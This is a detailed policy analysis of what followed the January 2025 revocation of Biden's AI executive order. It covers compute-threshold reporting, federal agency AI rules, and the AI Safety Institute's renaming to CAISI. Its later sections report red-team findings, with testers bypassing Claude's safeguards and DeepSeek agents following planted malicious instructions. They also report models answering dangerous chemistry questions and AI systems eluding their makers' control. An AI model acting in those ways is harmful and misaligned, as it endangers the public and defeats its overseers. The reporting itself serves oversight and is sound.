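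The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks (Federal Register, 2023). The department proposed these rules in January 2024 but did not finish them either. Without final rules, this plan did not require cloud companies to report a foreign developer that rented their computers for a large training run.

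### Whether any model had passed the threshold

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. Independent estimates support the statement about models. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, identified Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the month after the revocation.

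A training run above the threshold had probably finished before then. Musk announced in early January that the main stage of Grok-3's training was complete and had used ten times as much computation as Grok-2, Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Epoch AI puts Grok-2 at about 3 × 10^25 operations, which would make the new run about 3 × 10^26. Epoch's direct estimate for Grok-3 is higher, at 4.6 × 10^26.

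Other leading models of the time were well below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10^25 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 3.6 × 10^25. It inferred both figures from test scores, a method that is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even if both estimates were too low by that factor, neither model would reach the threshold. Epoch AI's estimates cover only publicly known models, and it could not calculate a figure for some important ones, including OpenAI's o1.

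The reporting duty also covered planned models, so it still had an effect when no released model exceeded the threshold, and the survey could produce reports in 2024. The safety organizations valued this advance notice most. If the quarterly rule had been final, the first notices of 2025 would have been due on 15 January, five days before the revocation, and would have covered plans up to July.

### Responses in January 2025

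In *AI #100*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), whose weekly AI newsletter has many readers in the safety community, called the compute threshold the most important part of the order. He had seen several claims that it was also the part that would not survive, because agencies had already carried out most of the rest. If so, he wrote, state action would be even more necessary, and he would consider the argument for leaving the matter to the federal government tested and refuted. Opponents of state AI bills had often made that argument.

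The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #46* described the revocation as the new administration's most significant official action on AI so far and did not criticize it. The newsletter gave more space to measures from Biden's last weeks that Trump had not revoked. One was an export-control rule on advanced chips, which used the revoked order's threshold of 10^26 operations to define the models it controlled. Another was an order on AI data centers that called for monitoring and reporting on model development at the facilities it covered. Trump told reporters he would keep the data-center order. In that first week, people concerned about frontier models could still hope that other federal rules would provide some of the oversight lost with the revoked order.

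Americans for Responsible Innovation was almost welcoming. Its *Trump Repeals Biden AI Executive Order* quotes its executive director, Eric Gastfriend, as saying that Trump still had "a strong foundation" for AI policy, dating back to an order from his first term. When the replacement order appeared three days later, Gastfriend called it "a placeholder" until the administration could develop a full strategy, according to MacKenzie's *Trump Issues AI Executive Order*, written for the organization. Robusto thought the revocation would have limited immediate effect and was more worried about losing the AI Safety Institute.

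The organization lobbies members of both parties and wanted to influence the action plan that Trump had just ordered, so it had good reason to avoid a public fight. Its mild tone is therefore poor evidence that it thought reporting unimportant. But Robusto's analysis also gave a substantive reason for the mild tone: losing a rule that had never taken effect was less serious than losing a working institute would be.

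Specialists outside the safety organizations were divided. *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that some predicted companies would feel free to resist safety efforts. A Brookings Institution fellow expected some continuity because they doubted that Trump would want advanced models to reach China or other hostile powers. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, was delighted by the revocation. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him attributing Biden's order to "AI doomers & decels", mocking terms for people who fear an AI catastrophe or want to slow the technology down.

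### The objection to the Defense Production Act

According to Robusto, some Republicans in Congress called the reporting requirement a misuse of the Defense Production Act. Robusto thought the proposed rule was unlikely to survive in its existing form. A Mercatus Center paper contrasted the order's broad social concerns, including discrimination and job losses, with the national-defense statute that its testing and reporting provisions relied on.

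The text of the act gave the government a reasonable reply. It authorizes the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when necessary to administer the act, and it expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security regularly surveys other industries under this power. The bureau argued that military equipment, intelligence systems and cybersecurity software would increasingly depend on frontier models, so the government needed to know which companies could build them, whether the models worked reliably and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. It said the government also had to prepare for hostile states and terrorists who might use similar models.

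This reasoning justifies a survey better than permanent supervision. A study of an industry has a limited purpose, whereas the proposed rule would have required safety information every quarter from companies that might never sell a model to the armed forces. The bureau's broad view of defense could justify similar demands on almost any important technology. A court might still have upheld the rule because the act is broadly worded, but no company appears to have challenged the survey, and the revocation came before anyone could test the rule in court. Congress could have removed most of the legal doubt by passing a law that required reporting on frontier models.

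### Confidential reports

The Defense Production Act also required the government to keep companies' answers confidential unless the president determined that withholding them would harm national defense. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that little is publicly known about how the exchanges worked in practice.

There were sound reasons for secrecy. A report might describe a weakness in a company's security or explain how testers got a model to help with a weapon, and publishing either could cause the harm the government wanted to prevent. Companies would also have been less candid if competitors could read their training plans.

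Because the reports were secret, it is hard to say how much the country lost when the requirement ended. No public record shows that a report led officials to repair a vulnerable system, warn a company or change a policy. Outsiders also cannot tell whether developers left out awkward results. The safety organizations' case for the requirement therefore rested on the potential benefits of regular reporting, with almost no evidence of what the first round had achieved. California and New York later required developers to make some safety information public.

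### Computation as a measure of danger

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The amount of compute used in training gives some indication of how capable a model is likely to be, but it does not measure any particular danger.

Better training methods weaken the connection between computation and ability over time. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that first required 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold, would require an eighth of that after three years, and its developer would not have to report it. Chaudhry acknowledged this trend and proposed a registry of large collections of advanced chips as a further check on who could train powerful models.

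On the day of the revocation, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that the Center for AI Safety described as a rival to OpenAI's o1 in reasoning, mathematics and programming. Yet neither R1 nor V3, the model from which DeepSeek built it, is on Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The proposed rule covered only American companies and people in the United States, so it probably would not have applied to DeepSeek, but an American developer could use similar methods. R1 and o1 also perform better by using more computation while they answer a question, which a threshold for training computation does not count.

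A fixed threshold also gradually covers models that are no longer exceptional. Epoch AI's projections assumed that the largest training runs would grow 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, a model that once led the field would have used about one percent as much computation as the leading model three years later. Epoch AI's middle projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2027 ranged from about 10 to 80.

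In response to part of this criticism, supporters of the threshold pointed out that it only determined which companies to question before training began, and that officials would later judge the danger from test results. It also spared small companies, since only very rich ones could afford to cross it. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to keep the conditions up to date. Other governments faced the same problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25 operations.

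Raising the computation threshold could have kept the list of companies manageable, but it would also have exempted more small, efficient models. A better rule would probably have combined computation with other indicators, such as results on standard tests or the abilities of a developer's earlier models.

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which uses classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyber operations to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". At least for cyberattacks, these tests address the safety organizations' original worry more directly than a count of computing operations does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine covered models before sharing them with other trusted partners. But participation is voluntary,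 and the research service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part.

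## How much the revocation took away

Alexandra Reeve Givens, chief executive of the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought the revocation changed little because federal agencies had already done most of what Biden asked of them. "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded," she told the Associated Press in an article published by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Accountable Tech's *Statement on President Trump’s Repeal of White House Order on AI* took the opposite view, that the protections disappeared with the order. Which view is right depends on the part of the order.

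### The two positions

Givens's argument fits most of the order's text. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, counted more than 100 requirements for federal agencies in the order, and many of these were single tasks with a deadline. An agency told to publish a report within 180 days was finished once the report came out, and companies, agencies and state governments could go on using the report after the order was revoked. Givens also told the trade publication MeriTalk (*Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*) that the work largely matched the AI priorities Trump had set in his first term. That gave some reason to expect that parts of it would last.

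Americans for Responsible Innovation also called the immediate impact limited, but in its analysis, Robusto divided the order's products into standalone projects, guidelines, programs and regulations, and thought only the standalone projects were likely to survive. M-24-10, the OMB memorandum on agencies' own use of AI, looked especially vulnerable because Trump's replacement order had singled it out for revision and the administration disliked its language about AI that affects rights and safety.

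The case for a larger loss starts with the order's ongoing duties. Developers had to keep reporting, and agencies had to keep testing the systems they used. Even finished guidance needs officials to support and update it. In *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, O'Brien and Parvini (2025) reported Nelson's view that the replacement order's review of past work implied an intention to undo it. Gastfriend told them that agencies had already frozen work on Biden's AI policies. The ACLU of Florida warned that the administration was discarding basic precautions, such as regular testing and a senior official in each agency responsible for AI. Accountable Tech urged Congress to pass a comprehensive law, which a later president could not have revoked by executive order.

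### What happened to each measure

| Measure | Legal footing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on frontier models | The order, using the Defense Production Act | Ended on 20 January 2025; the regulatory freeze stopped the proposed quarterly rule the same day |
| Reporting by cloud providers on foreign customers' large training runs | The order, using emergency economic powers | The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but never finished it; the freeze stopped it on 20 January 2025 |
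| OMB's rules for agencies' use of AI (M-24-10) | The order and two statutes, from 2020 and 2022 | Outlived the revocation; OMB replaced them with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025 |
| Public inventories of agencies' AI uses | The 2022 statute | Continued |
| NIST's standards documents | NIST's own powers; voluntary | Outlived the revocation; in July 2025 the administration called for changes to the main one |
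| EEOC guidance on hiring software | Title VII and the Americans with Disabilities Act | The EEOC took it off its website within days of the order of 23 January 2025 |
| Labor Department guidance for federal contractors | The order, and Executive Order 11246 on contractors | Disappeared from the department's website in early 2025, after Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 |
| Labor Department best practices for employers | The order; voluntary | Still online in February 2025; The Guardian later counted them among the measures the administration had removed |

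By itself, the revocation ended the order's only active requirement for private companies, the reporting duty. It also cancelled any unfinished assignments to agencies and withdrew the instructions that had led to the two Commerce Department proposals. The separate freeze on rulemaking would have stopped both proposals even if Trump had left Biden's order in place. Everything else in the table changed only after a further decision. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* makes the same distinction.

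On the first day, the AI safety organizations lost only one completed survey and the prospect of regular reports. The AI Safety Institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it under older powers. The civil-rights groups' losses took longer. Guidance for employers began to disappear within days, the rules for federal agencies changed in April 2025, and agencies were still deciding in 2026 which of their systems those rules covered. These losses attract less attention than a revocation, but they may matter more to people applying for federal jobs or benefits.

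### Standards and guidance

NIST published its main document on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order. Under the order, it added a companion on generative AI, which produces text, images and similar material. Both documents have always been voluntary for companies. They remained in place after the revocation, but the government's support for them weakened. M-24-10 had encouraged agencies to draw on the framework, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the Labor Department's best practices. The matching passage of M-25-21 mentions none of the three. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change.

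The EEOC's guidance is the clearest case of a loss that people wrongly attribute to the revocation. McGuireWoods' *Trump Administration Executive Orders Seek to Deregulate Artificial Intelligence* dates the EEOC's document on hiring software to May 2023, and a joint statement by four agencies on discrimination in automated systems to April 2023. Biden signed his order after both, in October 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (Capezza, Piercey and colleagues, 2025) linked the guidance's removal to Trump's replacement order, but that order's review covered actions taken under Biden's order, so it did not require the EEOC to remove earlier guidance. The agency's new leadership probably chose to do so.

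The guidance had interpreted the law without adding to it. As Capezza and colleagues note, an employer whose software screens out applicants because of a disability would generally still break the law. Employers lost a plain official explanation of how to avoid this, and applicants lost a government document to cite in complaints.

### From two categories to one

Shalanda Young, Biden's OMB director, issued rules for the government's own use of AI in M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). Russell Vought, Trump's OMB director, replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The changes are easy to miss because the new memorandum keeps much of the old one's structure.

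M-24-10 had two categories of risky AI. A system was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected a particular person's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output led to an action or decision that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or valuable assets. M-25-21 drops the environment from the list and merges the two categories into "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights, access to services, health, safety or infrastructure.

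The definitions in M-24-10 and M-25-21 both use the phrase "principal basis", though critics of M-25-21 often treat it as Trump's invention. The larger change is in the lists of uses that OMB presumes to be risky. Under M-24-10, the presumption applied to any listed use in which AI controlled or "significantly influence[d]" the outcome. Under M-25-21, it applies only if the AI is a principal basis for the decision. Suppose a program ranks applicants for a federal job and a manager reads the ranking before choosing. Under M-24-10, OMB would presume that the program affected rights because it influenced the choice. Under M-25-21, the agency can argue that the manager's judgment was the principal basis, so the presumption does not apply.

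Removing a listed use from the rules has also become easier. Under M-24-10, only an agency's chief AI officer could remove one, after a written risk assessment of the specific system, and the officer had to tell OMB within 30 days. M-25-21 lets another official make the decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB receives the decision on request. Agencies must still publish a summary of each decision. M-24-10 had already made chief AI officers responsible for promoting AI as well as managing its risks. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) puts more weight on promotion, calling the officers "change agents and AI advocates".

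The new list of presumed uses is shorter as well. It keeps facial recognition, crime forecasting, immigration risk assessments, medical diagnosis and federal benefits decisions. It omits student monitoring, emotion detection, child custody recommendations and the protection of voting systems. An agency can still decide that an omitted use meets the general definition, but it no longer has to presume that it does.

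### Which safeguards stayed

| Minimum practice | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use | Kept, in looser terms |
| Impact assessment | No use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | Kept without that condition; an official must sign to accept the risk |
| Independent review | By someone not directly involved in development | Kept, within the impact assessment |
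| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review at least once a year | Kept, with no fixed interval |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Kept |
| Human review on appeal | Where practicable | Kept "when appropriate" |
| Public involvement | Agencies must consult affected communities | Agencies must let users and the public comment, where appropriate |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required | Dropped |
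| Opting out in favor of a human | Where practicable | Dropped, except in some pilot programs |
| Checking for worse performance across demographic groups | Required | Dropped |

M-25-21 is broader in one respect. Its provisions on appeals and public involvement cover all high-impact AI, not only rights-impacting AI as before. It also kept the chief AI officers and regular testing that the ACLU of Florida had feared losing. But an appeal is less useful to someone who isn't told that software contributed to a refusal.

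The rules on discrimination were cut back the most. M-24-10 required agencies to check whether a rights-impacting system was less accurate for some demographic groups, and whether it used other information as a substitute for race, age or another protected characteristic. An agency had to correct disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system for decisions.

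A program that looks for fraud in benefit claims might wrongly flag 2 percent of honest claimants in one group and 6 percent in another. M-24-10 required an agency using such a program to look for that gap. No practice in M-25-21 expressly requires anyone to calculate the two rates, although a careful official might do so when assessing the program's effects on civil rights.

Vought kept some provisions on discrimination in the rules. Agencies must describe any data they hold about legally protected groups, plan how to reduce harms "such as unlawful discrimination", and watch for effects that may violate civil-rights law. The rules no longer use the terms "equity", "underserved communities" and "algorithmic discrimination". M-24-10 had taken its definitions of all three from Executive Order 14091, which Trump revoked on the same day as the AI order, so these passages were at risk from that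 day.

One small edit may matter more than the missing terms. M-24-10 listed outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect" among the sources of risk, while M-25-21 lists outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". The new wording leaves out discriminatory effects, which are the subject of disparate-impact doctrine. Trump issued an order against that doctrine about three weeks after M-25-21.

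Federal statutes help explain why so much else survived. M-25-21 states that the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue it. Before Trump returned to office, GAO had pressed OMB to produce the guidance that federal law mandated. Trump could cancel Biden's order, but OMB still had to give agencies some guidance of this kind.

The change of memorandum also delayed the safeguards. Agencies had to follow M-24-10's minimum practices or stop using the AI by 1 December 2024, unless they had a waiver or an extension. The rules had been binding for only seven weeks when Trump revoked the order. M-25-21 gave agencies a new 365-day period to comply, so an agency could run a high-impact system without the new safeguards until 3 April 2026.

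### What agencies reported in 2026

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) told agencies to list their AI uses and report any waivers from the minimum practices. The combined inventory contains 3,611 uses, excluding those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the increase over 2024 at 105 percent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69 percent. The figures differ because they start from different totals for 2024. Some of the growth reflects changes in reporting rather than new uses of AI. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to include research projects.

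Agencies labeled 445 AI uses high-impact in 2025, or 12.3 percent of the total. In 2024 they labeled 351 uses rights- or safety-impacting, or 16.5 percent. NASA accounts for part of the drop in share because it has only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14 percent.

Brookings made a better comparison by matching more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years. Of the uses that agencies had flagged under Biden, 175 (85 percent) kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Those 32 included nine Justice Department uses in law enforcement, such as machine-learning tools that help FBI offices decide which threats to examine first. In more than half of all downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained the label. These figures are evidence against a wholesale retreat, but they cannot show how agencies would have classified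 newer systems under the old rules.

Agencies put a further 110 uses in a new group, for those they had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, told FedScoop that officials would find it easier to judge whether AI played any part in a decision than whether it was the principal basis for the decision.

Many agencies were not ready when the compliance deadline arrived on 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what it learned after contacting 28 of them:

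- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for its 90 high-impact systems in use, after retiring four others or moving them back to an earlier stage.
- The Energy Department decided that two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory were not high-impact after all, which exempted them.
- The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had posted no update and did not respond to FedScoop. Homeland Security's systems included Mobile Fortify, an app with which agents photograph people and identify them by face.

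According to Brookings, more than 85 percent of the high-impact systems in use lacked at least some of the required information about safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell from a blank entry whether an agency skipped a test. Waivers, which critics of M-24-10 had seen as a major weakness, have been rare. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* reviewed about 20 compliance plans from 2025, and no agency said it had approved one. An agency has little need for a waiver if it can decide that a system is not high-impact or call it a pilot, since M-25-21 exempts pilots of limited size and duration. Nearly 60 percent of the uses whose stage is known were pilots or at an earlier stage.

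Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that M-25-21 had kept a significant number of the Biden practices, and that agencies had been working on them since March 2024. Anex-Ries was more worried by a later decision on hiring. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for hiring decisions. OPM reasoned that the AI is usually not the principal basis if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting its recommendation.

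Anex-Ries objected that a program that summarizes and recommends candidates will strongly affect who gets the job, yet an agency following OPM's advice does not have to test it first. OPM's reasoning also assumes that officials have time for a real review. That October, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that a technology official at the Agriculture Department no longer thought the department could sustain such human involvement after staff cuts. If a hurried manager accepts a program's ranking without review, the ranking becomes the principal basis for the decision, and the safeguards should apply.

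## What became of the AI Safety Institute

In January 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation worried more about losing the AI Safety Institute than about losing the reporting requirement. The institute tested frontier models for the Commerce Department. It survived the revocation and was still testing models in late 2026, but by then it had been renamed twice, had a narrower mission and no longer published its results.

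### Why it outlived the order

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order never mentions the institute, though many people assumed from the timing that the order had created it. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST, using powers NIST already had. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs NIST to develop measurements and voluntary standards for trustworthy AI, and older laws let federal laboratories do joint research with companies. The revocation cancelled some of the institute's assignments, such as guidance on red-teaming, but did not abolish the institute.

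Because no statute named the institute or required the Commerce Department to keep it, a new secretary could close it, rename it or change its work without asking Congress. In 2024 a coalition of more than 45 organizations and companies asked Congress to give the institute its own legal basis, but Congress had not done so when Trump took office. A House committee approved a bill for that purpose in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

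### What it did under Biden

Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) put the institute's staff at about 30, in Washington and San Francisco, with recruits from Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The institute already worked mainly on assessing AI risks to public safety and national security.

The institute could not compel a company to submit a model, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The institute's testers would set a model tasks, compare its scores with those of earlier models, try to get around its safeguards and report back to the developer. The developer then decided what to do about the findings.

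The institute published two such tests in late 2024, both carried out with its British counterpart. One covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most cases the American testers got past the model's safeguards and obtained answers it should have refused to give. The other covered OpenAI's o1, which solved 18 of 40 public cybersecurity challenges (45 percent), compared with 14 (35 percent) for the best of the other models tested. The gap is small enough that a different selection of challenges might have narrowed or widened it considerably. Both tests also examined biology and software development, but neither measured whether the model treated people differently because of race or sex.

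In January 2025 the institute also issued a second draft of its voluntary guidance for developers on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The draft recommended that developers estimate a model's dangerous abilities before building it, protect it from theft and test it before release.

### The alarm of February 2025

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced her departure in early February 2025. On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 people at NIST (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). NIST had about 3,400 employees, so the plan could have removed roughly one in seven.

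The institute stood to lose a far larger share of its staff because it was so new that most of them were still on probation. Probation usually lasts for the first year in a federal job and makes an employee easier to dismiss. The administration was choosing whom to dismiss by probationary status, regardless of the work they did, so the institute could have lost most of its staff.

Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group concerned with catastrophic risks, said the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological dangers from AI. He thought the savings would be trivial. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". His organization had reacted mildly to the revocation a month earlier, which suggests it was sincere when it said it feared cuts at NIST more.

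Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the civil-liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, also objected. She had said in January that the order's work was complete. She argued that eliminating the institute would not make American companies more competitive, and that the whole industry needed somebody to coordinate work on safe and effective tools.

The critics had one reason for hope. Howard Lutnick, whom the Senate confirmed as commerce secretary on the day of the reports, had praised NIST's scientists at his confirmation hearing. He had said he wanted the United States to set light-touch AI standards that the rest of the world would follow. Even so, Meyer thought the institute was "effectively done for".

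That prediction was wrong, since the department kept the institute and later signed up more developers. It is much less clear how many staff left, because the February reports described only a plan and neither the department nor the press appears to have published a count of dismissals and resignations. The Associated Press still referred only to "departures" in November 2026. Green-Lowe's fear that the government would lose its expertise may have been partly justified, but there is too little public evidence to be sure.

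### New instructions for outside researchers

The institute also ran a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits that contributed research on testing and standards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta joined, but Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla did not. Members signed a cooperative research agreement, a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and outside organizations.

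In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a new version of this agreement, which no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted from them. The earlier version had encouraged members to work on finding and correcting model behavior that discriminated by gender, race, age or wealth. The new one prioritized reducing "ideological bias", the phrase in Trump's replacement order, and dropped work on labeling AI-generated content and tracing its origin.

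The change removed the study of discrimination from researchers' work with the government, so those who wanted to stay in the consortium had good reason to propose something else. It did not forbid universities from studying discrimination with their own money.

### The first renaming

Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He said officials had for too long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Robertson's *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* described its focus as shifting from overall safety toward national security and American dominance of AI standards.

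The center kept much of the institute's work, including making voluntary agreements with developers, writing guidelines and testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. But Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", to evaluate foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence, and to resist what he considered burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments.

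The emphasis on demonstrable risks makes sense for an office of about 30 people, which cannot investigate every imaginable danger. It is less suited to the risk many AI safety organizations feared most, a future system that escapes its developers' control, because it may be too late to prevent that by the time anyone can demonstrate the risk. By September 2026, according to the Associated Press, there had been alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control.

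The center's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, illustrates the new mission. The center tested several DeepSeek models against American ones and found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These are ordinary safety findings that the old institute could have produced. But the center also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's political claims, and Lutnick cited the evaluation as a reason not to rely on foreign AI.

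### More developers under agreement

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced on 5 May 2026 that the center had reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Testing agreements now covered five of the leading American developers, up from two when Biden left office. xAI had stayed out of the earlier consortium.

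The agreements allow the center to test models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may lack the information, or it may have a safeguard that a determined user or a thief could remove. Testers can distinguish these cases by testing the model without the safeguard.

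The center's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, also continued. They signed a research agreement in February 2025, the month of the reported dismissals, which led to a test published in October 2026 on a subject the government chose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test, DualChem, as a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

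Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached about 67 percent. Their decisions about whether to answer were more worrying. The researchers did not find the pattern they expected, in which models refuse when the risk is high and the benefit low, and help when the reverse is true. Models usually answered even when they had recognized that a question might have a dangerous use. Scale is keeping the test data private so that developers cannot train models on it, which makes high scores more trustworthy but the questions harder for outsiders to check.

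### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump brought advance testing back into presidential policy with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this from the classified cyber tests.
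2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order expressly states that this section does not authorize a mandatory license or permit. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or take part and release the model regardless of the test results. Biden's reporting requirement did not let officials block a release either, but companies had to provide the information it required.

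An earlier draft, which Trump rejected in May, would have allowed up to 90 days of access, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The draft also left the commerce secretary out of the consultations. The final order includes the secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but only as one of several officials whom the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must consult. The order does not name the center, which had been testing frontier models since 2024.

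Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the new process to draw on the center anyway because much of the government's technical expertise was there. It may well have done so. But the order covers only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify as a covered frontier model, so any government testing of it would still depend on the center's own agreements.

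The order went further than Biden's in warning potential victims. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could find software flaws and distribute fixes. The administration launched it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026). The order also directed officials to make defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Future of Life Institute and others had wanted early information about models largely so that someone could act on it before an attacker did, and the clearinghouse gives officials a way to do so.

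Critics of the order objected that the administration had already cut the teams needed to do the testing. They had a strong case about CISA, which lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. The objection is harder to check for the center, because nobody outside the government knows how many staff it had in June 2026. It had about 30 in January 2025.

The public also knows little about how the arrangement works. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's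 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Keeping the cyber tests secret is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them or an attacker could learn from them, but it is less obvious why the general terms of a voluntary arrangement should be secret.

### The end of public reports

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. The Wall Street Journal first reported the order, citing several people familiar with the matter (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). On 26 June Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser about the reports. In November the Associated Press found that the center had stopped publishing its research.

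Scale's chemistry test came out in October, so partners could still publish some joint work. But Scale announced it, and a company that sells testing to both governments and developers is a poor substitute for a public body that reports its findings. When testers got past most of Claude's safeguards under Biden, the result was public, and customers, rival developers and state legislators could use it. Under the 2026 practice, only the developer and the government may learn of a similar finding.

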